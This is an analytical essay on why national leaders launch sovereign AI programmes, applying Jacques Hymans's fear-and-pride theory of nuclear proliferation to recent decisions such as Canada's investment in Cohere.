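# Leaders' ideas of the nation and the decision to launch a sovereign AI drive

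## Sovereign AI and the question of who decides

Sovereign AI usually means artificial intelligence that a country builds or runs under its own control, so that no foreign company or government can switch it off or change its terms. Many governments now spend public money on it, and prime ministers and presidents often announce the spending in person. On 29 October 2026, in Montréal, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, committed his government to buying up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. In the official release, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), he gave as his reason that sovereignty now depends on "our ability to build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms". In return, Cohere promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada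 by 2030, invest at least C$1.7 billion in computing infrastructure there, and remain headquartered and incorporated in Canada.

It is unclear whether another leader in Carney's office would have done the same. His opponents doubted the need for the investment. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Conservative MP Adam Chambers asked what gap the government was filling in a country with very large pension funds. But Chambers also welcomed Cohere's growth and withheld judgement on the deal until the government published its terms, so his comments don't show that a Conservative prime minister would have refused. Canada was also moving in this direction before Carney took office. Justin Trudeau was prime minister in 2024, when Ottawa promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing capacity (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up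 to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). Carney's commitment was between six and seven times as large. The increase may be partly due to Carney himself, but it could equally be due entirely to AI becoming more important and American suppliers coming to look less dependable over those two years.

### What counts as a sovereign AI drive

A sovereign AI drive is a commitment by a head of government to build AI models, computing capacity or chips under national control. These drives vary widely in size, so it helps to sort government efforts into four levels of ambition.

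The least ambitious course is to buy foreign models and services and adapt them to local needs. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Michael Froman, head of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points to Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, an American service with a European board and staff that operates only on European soil. He suspects this may be the closest America's allies come to true digital sovereignty. But the London think tank Chatham House notes that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, wherever they store it. Buying falls outside the definition of a drive because the country builds nothing of its own, but it is the cheaper alternative that a leader forgoes by deciding to build.

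Developers need data centres full of specialised chips to train an AI model, and users need them again every time they run it. In June 2026 British prime minister Keir Starmer announced a strategy for "sovereign compute" alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). His government's AI action plan counts privately owned computers in Britain, and even foreign partners' computers abroad, as tiers of national capacity beside the public ones, so the government had not been aiming for complete independence. Chatham House considers a fully homegrown British system economically and practically unrealistic.

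A government may go further and pay for a national model. India's electronics ministry unveiled three in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its developers trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It supports more than 100 Indian and international languages, as well as programming languages, and runs without an internet connection. The company behind the two smaller models trained them from scratch on Google's chips in Google's cloud, so a national model can still be built on foreign hardware.

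The most ambitious course is to try to build a frontier model, one at or near the best general capability available at the time. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate this level, and cites the Stargate Project, a 2025 plan for US$500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called his firm one of very few in the world building frontier AI at a global scale. The sums involved give reason to doubt this. Cohere's funding round has a target of C$7 billion, including Ottawa's share, while Froman put the AI-related capital spending that American firms planned for 2026 at US$650 billion or more. Carney's commitment looks like support for a national model that is described as a frontier one.

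### Reasons that would move any leader

In a structural explanation, threat, wealth, institutions or dependence would push any leader in the same position towards the same choice. If one of these is enough to explain the decision, Carney's beliefs about Canada hardly matter. There are five main explanations of this kind.

*Security.* Most governments cite national security when they justify building AI at home. Canada published its first national security strategy in more than two decades on the day of the Cohere announcement, and BetaKit's *Canada's new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* reports that the strategy lists frontier AI alongside great-power rivalry and pandemics as a challenge to weather. In Britain, the government's Sovereign AI Fund has invested in Agon, a start-up building a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI. The Cabinet Office's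 *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* gives reducing reliance on overseas technology as one reason for the investment. On this account, the danger explains the decision to build AI at home. But Carney's own government wrote the strategy that names the danger, so we can't tell from it how a different prime minister would have judged the same situation.

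*Domestic interests.* Companies, investors and research institutes press for public money whoever is in office. A Canadian industry lobby, the Council of Canadian Innovators, responded to the security strategy by arguing that autonomy depends on Canadian ownership of the technology, which would also benefit Canadian owners. Western Standard's *Conservatives seek ethics probe into Carney's $1.6 billion AI deal* reports that Conservative MPs asked for an ethics investigation into Patrick Pichette, head of the federal digital agency, who had sat on Cohere's board and been a partner in a venture capital firm that invested in it. Pichette told MPs that he had resigned both posts before joining the government, was placing his remaining stake in the venture firm in a blind trust, and would take no part in decisions on Cohere. The Conservatives' allegation does not establish why Carney invested.

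*Prestige.* Saudi Arabia's national strategy aims for global leadership in AI by 2030, France wants to be an AI "powerhouse", and Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in its region. Any leader of a country that sees itself this way might feel bound to keep up with its peers. This account is the hardest of the five to separate from the leader's own thinking, because pride in the nation can belong to the public, the office or the leader personally.

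The hope of economic return explains why a country wants an AI industry better than it explains why the state should own part of one. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) describes plans for a homegrown model, at a reported cost of about US$6 billion, and for 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040. Chatham House traces Japan's interest in AI partly to a sharp fall in its working population, a pressure that every Japanese prime minister will face for decades. But Chambers's objection about Cohere applies here too. He argued that if the terms were good for investors, enough private capital should have come forward.

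*Dependence on American or Chinese suppliers.* The United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, according to Froman. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer. A European Commission spokesman said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and Britain's AI minister called access to AI capabilities essential, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*.

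Dependence is probably the strongest of the five for the countries now launching drives, because it affects so many of them at once. The order of events supports it only in part. South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026) reports that Carney presented his AI strategy, with a warning that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians, about a week before the American order. The cut-off therefore cannot have caused that strategy, though it may have made the October investment easier to defend. PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) offers stronger support, reporting that the European Commission unveiled its own plan to reduce dependence on American technology one day before Carney's. When different leaders act within a day of each other, they are more likely to be responding to a shared cause than acting alike because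 of similar personalities.

Yet governments that share this dependence have responded in very different ways. The United Arab Emirates moved closer to the United States and agreed to host the first foreign site of OpenAI's Stargate. Saudi Arabia is funding its own Arabic models, while Chinese companies supply much of its cloud computing. South Korea announced US$75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning that no critical part of the system would depend on a foreign company or government. Differences in wealth, energy and industry must explain some of this variation, but it is hard to tell from a few years of AI policy how much is due to the leaders themselves.

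### Why nuclear history is relevant

Nuclear weapons provide a much longer record of the same difficulty. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, has already compared work on AI rules with her country's past diplomacy against the spread of the bomb, as reported in The News International's *Australia eyes AI as major foreign policy challenge to gobal democracy*. She was concerned with how to restrain a technology, but the nuclear record is just as useful for studying why leaders want one.

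In 2006 the political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, drew attention to a gap. A large and fast-growing number of states could build nuclear weapons, and fewer than ten had them. "Could build" has a definite meaning here, which Hymans took from earlier work by Stephen Meyer and Richard Stoll. A state counted as capable if it had, among other things:

- experience of mining and metallurgy, and a heavy construction industry
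- 200 megawatts of installed electrical capacity
- its own production of steel, nitric acid and electronic ignition systems
- chemists, physicists and engineers, with three years' experience of running a nuclear reactor of any size
- uranium deposits of its own, until an international market opened up in 1970

Forecasters who looked only at states' capability to build nuclear weapons overestimated how many would do so. In the 1960s the US government and others expected between fifteen and twenty-five nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. Estimates made in the 1970s reached as high as thirty-five by the end of the 1980s. In the early 1990s forecasters commonly expected Germany and Japan to join soon. North Korea, a doubtful case when Hymans wrote, tested a weapon later in 2006, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

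Capability and motive together still do not explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan had proposed three motives: matching a rival's power, raising national self-esteem, and serving domestic groups that profit from a weapons programme. These closely resemble the security, prestige and domestic accounts of sovereign AI. Hymans replied that most capable states, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, had all three motives and still abstained. If any one motive were enough, there should be many more nuclear powers than there are.

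Hymans denies that outside pressure, usually identified with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, explains why these states did not build the bomb. He grants that the treaty's inspections and export controls helped some countries to stay without it. But the gap between the states that could build a bomb and those that did was already wide before these measures carried much weight in the mid-1970s, and inspectors long visited only the sites that governments chose to declare. His argument is weaker against the view that alliances held these states back. Germany and Japan lived under American protection, and a believer in structural causes can say that they abstained because American weapons defended them. This explanation fits Sweden less well, since it belonged to no alliance. The list of requirements also sets a low bar, and some states that met it may have been many years and much expense away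 from a weapon.

The facts of a country's position may not settle the matter, as a document from India shows. In 1965 the political scientist Stephen Cohen typed up thirty-four arguments about the nuclear bomb then current among Indian elites. They come in opposed pairs: the bomb would deter an attack or invite one, it was cheap or expensive, and national prestige would rise if India built it or if India refused. People in the same country in the same year, facing the same neighbours, drew opposite conclusions, so someone had to choose between them.

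Capability and threat therefore do not determine the outcome. This does not prove that leaders decide it, because alliances, institutions or chance might do so instead. Hymans argues that the few leaders who chose the bomb combined fear of a foreign rival with pride in their nation's ability to face it. He was writing about nuclear weapons, so extending his argument to AI is an inference. Among other important differences, decisions to build the bomb were rare, whereas national AI plans are already common, so the question for AI is why some leaders commit their countries to so much more than others in a similar position.

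### Two questions

Do individual leaders explain bold commitments to national AI? If some leaders act from fear and pride, are they harder to deter?

Deterrence prevents an action by convincing the person who decides that its expected cost exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose a prime minister values a proposed national chip programme at 10 on an arbitrary scale, and a foreign power threatens trade sanctions that would cost 30 on the same scale. If the prime minister thinks there is an even chance that the sanctions will be imposed, their expected cost is 15 and he or she drops the programme. If he or she puts the chance at one in four, the expected cost is 7.5 and the programme goes ahead. The same threat would also fail at even odds if the prime minister valued the programme at 20 because of what it would mean for the nation.

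Deterrence depends on how much a leader thinks the programme is worth and what they expect the other side to do. A foreign government that misjudges either may make threats that have no effect. Cutting off advanced chips does not depend on the leader's views, because a country without such chips cannot train a frontier model, however much its leader wants one.

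## How fear and pride lead a leader to choose the bomb

Hymans calls the choice of whether to build a bomb a "big decision" and thinks its consequences are too vast for anyone to reasonably weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. The arguments that Stephen Cohen collected in India in 1965 covered military strategy, diplomacy, the economy, domestic institutions and ethics. Nobody could confidently predict a bomb's effects in any of these areas, and its effects in one would alter its effects in the others. A leader who still has to choose must therefore rely on something other than such a calculation.

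He develops the point in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, the second chapter of *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, with help from two scholars who study decisions in different ways. Dennis Chong, who takes a rational-choice approach, argues that people act mainly on core values when their information is contradictory or missing and they can't wait for more. Ole Holsti, who drew on cognitive psychology, listed five settings in which a policy-maker's basic beliefs have the most direct effect on policy:

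1. The situation is ambiguous and open to several readings.
2. It is not routine, so standard procedures give no answer.
3. The decision falls to someone at the top of government who is fairly free of organisational constraints.
4. Events have taken the government by surprise.
5. The task is long-range planning, with all the uncertainty that involves.

Decisions to build nuclear weapons typically meet all of these conditions except surprise, which is only sometimes present. American Foreign Relations' *Decision Making*, a survey of research on foreign policy, gives a similar list from Margaret Hermann, who adds very high stakes. So Hymans isn't alone in expecting a leader's own views to matter more in these decisions than in routine ones.

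But a leader can have plenty of room for personal belief and still calculate. In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) reviewed Hymans' book and Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics*, and noted that the two differ over how rational decision-makers are and how revolutionary the decision is. Solingen explains nuclear choices mainly by the political and economic orientation of the ruling coalition. As Hymans summarises her work in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), politicians who want their societies open to the world tend to reject the bomb, and those who want them closed are more willing to consider it. A coalition that depends on exports might then have a clear reason to avoid the bomb even if nobody could foresee its military effects. Hymans is right only if no single interest of this kind outweighs all the rest, a stronger claim than that the decision is difficult.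 Potter and Mukhatzhanova ranked both books among the best work in the field but thought both tended to overinterpret their evidence.

### The leader's sense of the nation

Hymans explains the choice of the bomb by the leader's *national identity conception* rather than by calculation. This conception is the leader's own sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks among others.

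In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2021) recalls that he first planned to measure the identity of whole countries from their school history textbooks, assuming that a country's top policy-makers broadly shared it. His field research convinced him that leaders of the same country could see it very differently, so he turned to individual leaders. An identity that a whole society shares can make some policies unthinkable, but it leaves others open, and we can't tell from it which of those a government will choose. People can interpret a nation's symbols and memories in many ways. Most leaders adopt an interpretation already current in their society, and a few produce a new one, as Jawaharlal Nehru did in India.

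Hymans does not examine how a leader comes by a conception of the nation and requires only that it be stable by the time he or she takes office. This simplifies his task but leaves a selection problem. Suppose a country loses a war, and the defeat both brings a proud and fearful leader to power and convinces the generals that they need a bomb. The leader would get the credit for a programme that might have started anyway. Studies of leadership face this problem whenever the conditions that bring a certain kind of leader to power may also cause the policy.

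The word "naturally" is important in the definition because someone who thinks this way can see that the country is weak today and still set its goals as those of a great power. Charles de Gaulle opened his war memoirs by declaring that France cannot be France without greatness. When he saw mediocrity in French conduct, he treated it as an absurd anomaly and blamed the French people, not France. A conception like his mostly survives the events that change ordinary perceptions of threat and strength.

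People form such a conception largely by comparing their nation with particular foreigners. A leader's "key comparison other" is the foreign state or group against which the leader mainly defines the nation. It may be one country, a bloc such as the Communist states of the Cold War, or even all foreigners. Most foreign countries never fill this role for a given leader, and Hymans does not expect dealings with them to stir much emotion.

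### Four types of leader

Leaders make this comparison along two dimensions, which social psychologists call solidarity and status.

Solidarity concerns whether "we" and "they" have similar interests and values. An oppositional leader sees "us against them". A sportsmanlike leader also distinguishes us from them but places both within a wider community. Rivalry can still be intense, as it is between national teams at the Olympic Games. Much writing on international relations assumes that a nation needs an enemy to define itself. *The arrival of psychological constructivism* (Hymans, 2010) argues that this assumption misreads the experiments usually cited for it. People in those experiments routinely favour their own group when they rate others or share out resources, but they don't typically become hostile to outsiders. When fear drives people's attachment to the group, however, they typically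 develop an oppositional identity.

Status is how a leader ranks the nation against a rival. In Hymans' sense, a nationalist leader believes the nation is naturally the rival's equal or superior, and a subaltern leader believes it is naturally inferior. This meaning of "nationalist" is narrower than the everyday one. It implies no dislike of foreigners, and it excludes heads of government who accept a lower place for their country, often because they have absorbed stronger powers' opinion of it.

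| | Us and them, within a wider community | Us against them |
|---|---|---|
| **We are naturally their equals or superiors** | Sportsmanlike nationalist (pride without fear) | Oppositional nationalist (fear and pride) |
| **We are naturally below them** | Sportsmanlike subaltern (neither) | Oppositional subaltern (fear without pride) |

Hymans at first expected fear and loathing of a foreign enemy to be enough to make a leader want the bomb. In Australia he found that every prime minister from Robert Menzies to William McMahon feared and loathed Asian Communism, yet only John Gorton pushed strongly for an Australian bomb. On the flight out of Sydney, he thought of Donald Horowitz's finding that ethnic groups have little conflict when everyone knows which group ranks higher and much more when rank is unclear. This led him to add pride as a second dimension. He sorted the prime ministers on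 a napkin, and only Gorton came out as an oppositional nationalist. It is reasonable to improve a theory this way, but Gorton's case can't then serve as independent evidence that pride matters. Countries Hymans hadn't studied by then are a better test.

### How old emotions return

A leader's conception of the nation can stay inactive for long periods. To explain what activates it, Hymans borrows the idea that a person has several levels of self, such as parent, professional and member of a nation, and that circumstances determine which one is active. Significant dealings with the key comparison other activate a leader's national self, especially when the nation's survival seems to be at stake. Strong memories of the nation's past then return.

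These memories affect the leader's choice in two ways. They bias his or her reading of new information toward the existing conception, and they revive the original feelings, often at full or nearly full strength. The leader need not have lived through the events. Hymans cites a study of French intellectuals which found that the war of 1870 affected later generations more than earlier ones, and most of all a generation that had hardly been alive at the time. If each new dealing with the rival revives the same memories, fear and pride can last long enough to affect policy, although political scientists have usually considered emotions too brief and unpredictable to explain it.

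The psychological evidence for a fear that never weakens is mixed. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, report that in personal memory the feelings attached to bad events fade faster and further, on average, than those attached to good ones. That counts against such a lasting fear, but memory of a nation's past may work differently. Participants in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* recalled negative events in their nation's history more readily than positive ones. However, *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* reports that Western studies disagree on this, and that Americans in one of them showed a strong positive bias about their country's origins. None of these results settles the matter, because people can remember an event easily without feeling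 strongly about it.

Hymans took the point about undiminished fear from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who has since argued for a different view of fear. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) holds that humans inherited a circuit for detecting danger and defending themselves, but that fear is a product of cognition. In one respect this fits Hymans's account, in which leaders become afraid because of what they believe about the nation. It may fit less well with his claim that each type of conception has essentially the same emotional effects in every culture, since a fear that depends on thought could vary with how people think.

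### What fear does

Hymans defines fear as agitation and anxiety at an apparent danger, whether to life or to self-respect. He expects any oppositional leader to feel it when dealing with the rival, and he describes four effects of this fear.

*Higher estimates of the threat.* Frightened people fix their attention on whatever frightens them and give it overwhelming importance.

Fear reduces what psychologists call "cognitive complexity", the ability to draw new or fine distinctions when new information arrives. A frightened leader misses ambiguity in what the rival says and does, and confuses threats to the nation's standing with threats to its people's lives. He or she may also assume that more military force must make the country safer.

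*Urgency.* The leader wants to do something, almost anything, and stops looking for information before the search is complete. Stereotypes fill the gap.

A fearful leader may also want relief from the fear itself. Hymans regards this as the most important of the four, because actions that calm people do not always make them safer. His examples are witch hunts, prayers to protective deities and collecting objects that symbolise power.

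Hymans grants that a little fear can sharpen the mind, as research on American campaign advertising found, but holds that any substantial amount makes people think worse. Some psychologists would dispute that feelings then lead directly to action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, which covers experiments on road-safety messages, cites Baumeister and colleagues' judgement that the evidence for emotions directly causing behaviour is "neither extensive nor convincing". It also cites Schwarz and Clore, who argue that the onset of fear doesn't by itself predict what a person will do. Hymans partly agrees, since he also thinks frightened people may act in countless ways, and he uses pride to explain which action they take.

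### What pride does

Leaders who believe that their nation is naturally its rival's equal feel pride when they deal with that rival. They think highly of what their country could become if it tried, and because pride encourages effort, an exaggerated belief sometimes comes true. They also suffer from what psychologists call "illusions of control", the sense that accidents and mistakes happen to other people. Such leaders don't look hard for unintended consequences or pay much attention to how officials will carry out the policy, which is dangerous when the policy involves nuclear weapons.

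Pride also makes acting alone satisfying in itself, even where cooperation would achieve more. Hymans illustrates this with an 1865 speech in which the abolitionist Frederick Douglass asked that Black Americans have the chance to stand on their own legs, and fall if they could not. Accepting help can hurt a proud person more than the harm it prevents. The good feeling of pride also fades, so the leader keeps needing new proof of the nation's worth. Robert Jervis, a scholar of nuclear strategy, suggested that governments may often buy weapons as much to bolster their own confidence as for any other reason.

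The research behind these four effects is thinner than the research on fear, as Hymans admits. He relies partly on studies of self-esteem and self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can succeed at something) and extrapolates from personal pride to pride in a group. The self-efficacy studies treat confidence as varying widely from task to task, while Hymans means a general confidence in the nation. A leader could be proud of the country's soldiers but doubtful of its physicists, and the theory gives little guidance on what such a leader would do.

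### From fear to defiance

Pride determines whether a frightened leader confronts a danger or seeks protection from it. Hymans compares the process to the work of intelligence analysts, who first estimate what the enemy could do to us if we did nothing, and then what we could do about it. The first estimate alarms every oppositional leader. The second discourages an oppositional subaltern, who seeks protection, but leads an oppositional nationalist to conclude that the country can face the enemy alone.

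To such a leader, a nuclear weapon seems to answer a threat that looks enormous and urgent. The leader equates destructive force with political power, so rates the weapon very highly, and takes comfort in it because no other object symbolises power so well. The leader also believes that the nation's own scientists can build it, doesn't worry much about accidents, and would rather have a national bomb than an ally's promise of protection. A successful test would also prove the nation's worth to itself.

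Hymans takes the connection between fear and pride from the psychologist Kim Witte, who modelled how people respond to frightening messages. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* illustrates the model with drivers. Drivers who think that texting at the wheel is a serious danger, and that they are able to stop, will stop. Those who doubt that they can stop reduce their fear instead, for example by persuading themselves that they text safely. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* calls the first response danger control and the second fear control, and gives avoidance and minimising the threat as examples of fear control.

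This supports the division between defiance and avoidance, but it fits poorly with another part of the theory. In Witte's model, people who lack confidence seek relief from fear instead of dealing with the danger. Hymans argues that his most confident leaders also seek relief, by acquiring the ultimate symbol of power. He may be right that statesmen want both to deal with the danger and to relieve their fear, but Witte's model does not support this. Her model also concerns messages that recommend an effective remedy, and a leader considering the bomb has no assurance that it will be effective.

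### When the decision follows

Hymans considers an oppositional nationalist's arrival in office practically enough to produce a decision for the bomb if three conditions hold. The state must have some nuclear experience, though it need not have stockpiled plutonium or enriched uranium. It must have reasonably intense dealings with the key comparison other, since these revive the emotional memories. And the leader must have a fair degree of control over the state apparatus.

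Even leaders whom a cabinet or congress limits in most other matters can meet the requirement of control, because nuclear weapons programmes are often secret and under the top leader's close direction. Still, because all three conditions must hold, Hymans expects there to be more oppositional nationalist leaders than nuclear-armed states.

Hymans does not say how intense "reasonably intense" is, or how much control is a "fair degree". Anyone testing the theory needs to set these thresholds beforehand, or else explain away every leader who fits the type but builds nothing. For example, William McMahon, Gorton's successor in Australia, scored close to Gorton when Hymans measured how prime ministers' speeches portrayed the outside world, yet McMahon had tried to stop Gorton's drive for the bomb. Hymans replies that the count of speeches is only one indicator of a leader's conception of the nation,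 and not always the best. That may be so, but classifying a leader then depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

### Haste and commitment

Hymans predicts how leaders decide as well as what they decide. An oppositional nationalist chooses the bomb partly to express what the nation is, so the decision should come quickly and without serious study. The leader dismisses other policies and the technical and political problems that are bound to follow. *Understanding the Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* gives the example of India's Atal Behari Vajpayee, who told his men within weeks of taking office in 1998 that the matter did not need much thought. Researchers can test this prediction separately from the prediction about who chooses the bomb. If a fearful and proud leader chose it only after years of careful study, the case would fit Hymans's account of who wants the bomb but contradict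 his explanation of why.

The theory covers only the leader's decision. The weapon may follow within days or years, or never if the scientists fail or political opponents intervene. Hymans treats the decision as a yes or no. The proliferation scholars Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel object that a state that has made all the parts of a bomb but not assembled them already has an "opaque" arsenal, with some of the strategic effects of an open one. Hymans answers that India and Pakistan would not have destabilized their region so badly by bringing their arsenals into the open in 1998 if the difference were only one of style.

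Two forces make a leader's decision hard to undo. The first is *escalation of commitment*. People want to protect their self-esteem, so after making a complex and consequential decision they tend to become more certain it was correct, even as evidence against it mounts. Since the bomb engages the whole nation, Hymans expects colleagues and the public to rally behind the choice too. The second is bureaucratic momentum. Government agencies need an order to start but then keep going, either because they are devoted to carrying out political decisions or because their staff now have a stake in the work. They can sometimes defeat a later leader who wants to stop.

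"Control theory", a rival to escalation of commitment, resembles the ordinary idea that policy-makers learn from bad results and adjust. Countries do sometimes change course, as South Africa did when it dismantled the bombs it had secretly built. Momentum also makes leaders harder to study, because officials may keep a programme going under a new head of government who doesn't share the founder's view of the nation.

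### What each type should want

Hymans also predicts whether a leader will seek technological autonomy (the ability to build and run a technology without foreign permission or supply), resist the non-proliferation regime (the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its inspections and export controls), or ask a superpower to promise nuclear protection. He is less sure of these predictions because the decisions are smaller, and he thinks ordinary politics or cost-benefit analysis may explain them better.

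| Type of leader | Build the bomb? | Seek technological autonomy in nuclear energy? | Resist the non-proliferation regime? | Ask for a superpower's protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear, leaning towards yes |
| Oppositional subaltern | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
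| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear, leaning towards no |

An oppositional nationalist may depart from this pattern to pursue the bomb, for instance by joining the treaty because that is the quickest way to get the technology. Such a leader both wants and resents a superpower's protection, as Mao's China did with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Hymans thinks fear is the stronger motive, so he expects the leader to accept the protection for now and keep working on a national bomb.

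Oppositional subalterns badly want the safety they believe a bomb provides, but they doubt that their country could prevent accidents or build a force able to survive an attack and strike back. They also worry that their allies would abandon them for trying. So they rely on an ally's promise of protection, never quite believe it, and keep asking the ally to renew it. They avoid anything that might annoy the ally, including bold nuclear projects of their own.

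In an account he considers quite new, Hymans describes the sportsmanlike nationalist as a leader who is confident of handling any trouble a bomb would cause but sees no reason to cause it, and who may even think the nation gains more prestige by abstaining. This leader may still want an advanced nuclear industry, to develop the economy and show what the country can do, and may object to a treaty that divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Disarmament that bound everyone equally would be easier to accept. So a government can refuse the treaty, build sophisticated nuclear plants and still be telling the truth when it denies wanting a bomb. Pride is enough to make a leader seek technological autonomy, but seeking the weapon requires fear as well. This difference matters for AI because so many governments say they want autonomy.

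Hymans' later work raises a doubt about the sportsmanlike nationalist. In 2010 he praised a theory by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow in which states fight over honour and standing without fearing one another. Hymans accepted that anger, which he distinguishes sharply from fear, is a crucial link between the wish for esteem and conflict, and he thought a world where states fight this way was based on sportsmanlike identities. His 2006 theory has no place for anger. Under that theory, a proud leader who felt insulted but not threatened would count as a sportsmanlike nationalist and should leave the bomb alone, but it isn't obvious that he or she would.

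Sportsmanlike subalterns want no more nuclear technology than makes economic sense, and they strongly support the treaty because it gives them rights that their power alone might not secure. If a superpower protects them, they are satisfied with a weak promise of protection and may worry that a strong one will drag them into trouble.

### One rival at a time

Hymans argues that nobody has the information needed to calculate the effects of a bomb, so a leader who refuses it is acting on a sense of the nation just as much as a leader who builds it. He therefore rejects a contrast between mad leaders and sane ones. This is slightly at odds with his view that fear makes people reason worse, since oppositional leaders are the ones who feel it. But he does not think the others decide by sound calculation either.

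Oppositional nationalism describes how a leader sees the nation in relation to one particular rival. It is not a trait of character, so an anxious or boastful manner in private life is no evidence of it. The same leader may see another foreign country quite differently. A prime minister who fears a neighbouring state and considers the nation its equal, but cheerfully accepts a junior place beside a friendly superpower, is an oppositional nationalist towards the neighbour and a sportsmanlike subaltern towards the superpower. Hymans expects the relationship that motivates the leader most strongly to govern nuclear policy. He ranks fear with pride first, then fear alone, then pride alone, then neither, so in this example the relationship with the neighbour governs.

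In a footnote, Hymans makes a concession to structural explanations. An overwhelming threat could produce a kind of "counterfeit" of this fear and pride in a sportsmanlike nationalist. Hymans thinks such cases are very rare, because hardly any threat is so plain that people in the threatened country stop debating what it is. If such cases are more common than he supposes, the danger itself would account for some decisions to build the bomb, whatever the leader believed about the nation beforehand.

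## Testing the theory on France, Australia, Argentina and India

Hymans tested his theory on four countries that could all have built nuclear weapons. France and India built them, while Australia and Argentina did not. He wanted each pair to include one developed and one developing country, and the four to have faced the choice at different times. He also needed decisions old enough, and societies open enough, that he could read internal documents and interview the people involved. Much of the literature relies on outsiders' assessments, often from American agencies, and he thought this kept researchers repeating old errors.

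Practical matters also affected which countries Hymans chose. In his 2021 essay, he recalls that knowing the necessary languages was a major consideration, and that he added India late, after its nuclear tests of May 1998, because an adviser urged him to.

Hymans considers open societies a hard test of a theory about leaders. A prime minister who answers to a cabinet has less freedom than a dictator, so if leaders' ideas matter in Australia, they should matter in North Korea as well. But he chose the four countries by whether they had built the bomb, picking two that had and two that hadn't, so we can't use them to estimate how often a fearful and proud leader decides to build it.

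### Why the usual explanations fall short

American officials had suspected all four countries of seeking nuclear weapons, and accused Argentina of it as early as the late 1940s. In 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed Australia among eight states likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years unless there was a global test ban. Four of the eight (Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany) never acquired them.

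*Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* compares the usual reasons for building a bomb (technical capacity, a stronger neighbour, status, and pressure from a nuclear agency) with what the four countries did.

| Country | Able to build a bomb from | Stronger regional rival | Sought regional or great-power status | Well-placed nuclear agency | Decision for the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
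| Argentina | 1961 | Brazil, Britain | Yes | Yes, until the 1990s | None |
| Australia | 1961 | China | No | Yes, until the 1970s | None |
| France | 1950 | Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | 1954 |
| India | 1958 | China | Yes | Yes | 1998 (Hymans grants that this date is open to question) |

Argentina, France and India have the same yes-or-no answers for all four reasons, yet only France and India built the bomb, so no combination of those answers can explain the difference. Capability also predicts timing poorly. France decided to build a bomb four years after it became able to, while India took forty. Alliances don't explain the pattern either, since France was a close American ally in the 1950s and built the bomb, while Argentina was diplomatically isolated in the 1970s and 1980s and did not.

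But yes-or-no answers leave out how much threat each country faced. France's stronger rival was a nuclear superpower, and India had lost a border war to China in 1962. Argentina's neighbour Brazil never had a bomb, and although nuclear-armed Britain defeated Argentina in 1982, that war was over distant islands. Someone who thinks threat determines the decision could argue that Argentina faced less of it. Hymans' comparison shows only that having a stronger neighbour is not enough.

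### Counting what leaders say

Hymans gave up school textbooks as evidence and turned to political speeches, which allowed him to compare leaders of the same country. A leader's whole idea of the nation is too complex to measure, so *Measuring leaders' national identity conceptions*, the third chapter of his 2006 book, concentrates on how the leader positions the nation relative to its key comparison other. Hymans counted features of the speeches to rate each leader's opposition and nationalism, then plotted the two ratings on separate axes of a graph.

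Hymans preferred counting because of a mistake he made as a student in Paris. He told a French friend that France's history textbooks were biased against the United States. The friend disagreed, so Hymans tallied the positive and negative statements in the book he was reading and found that his friend was right.

Only five of the dozens of leaders he measured were unambiguously oppositional nationalists, according to the book's *Conclusion*. They include Pierre Mendès France and Atal Behari Vajpayee, whom he credits with the French and Indian decisions to build the bomb, and John Gorton, who tried to get one for Australia and failed. On the graph, the oppositional nationalists all fall in one quarter, and the other leaders are scattered over the rest.

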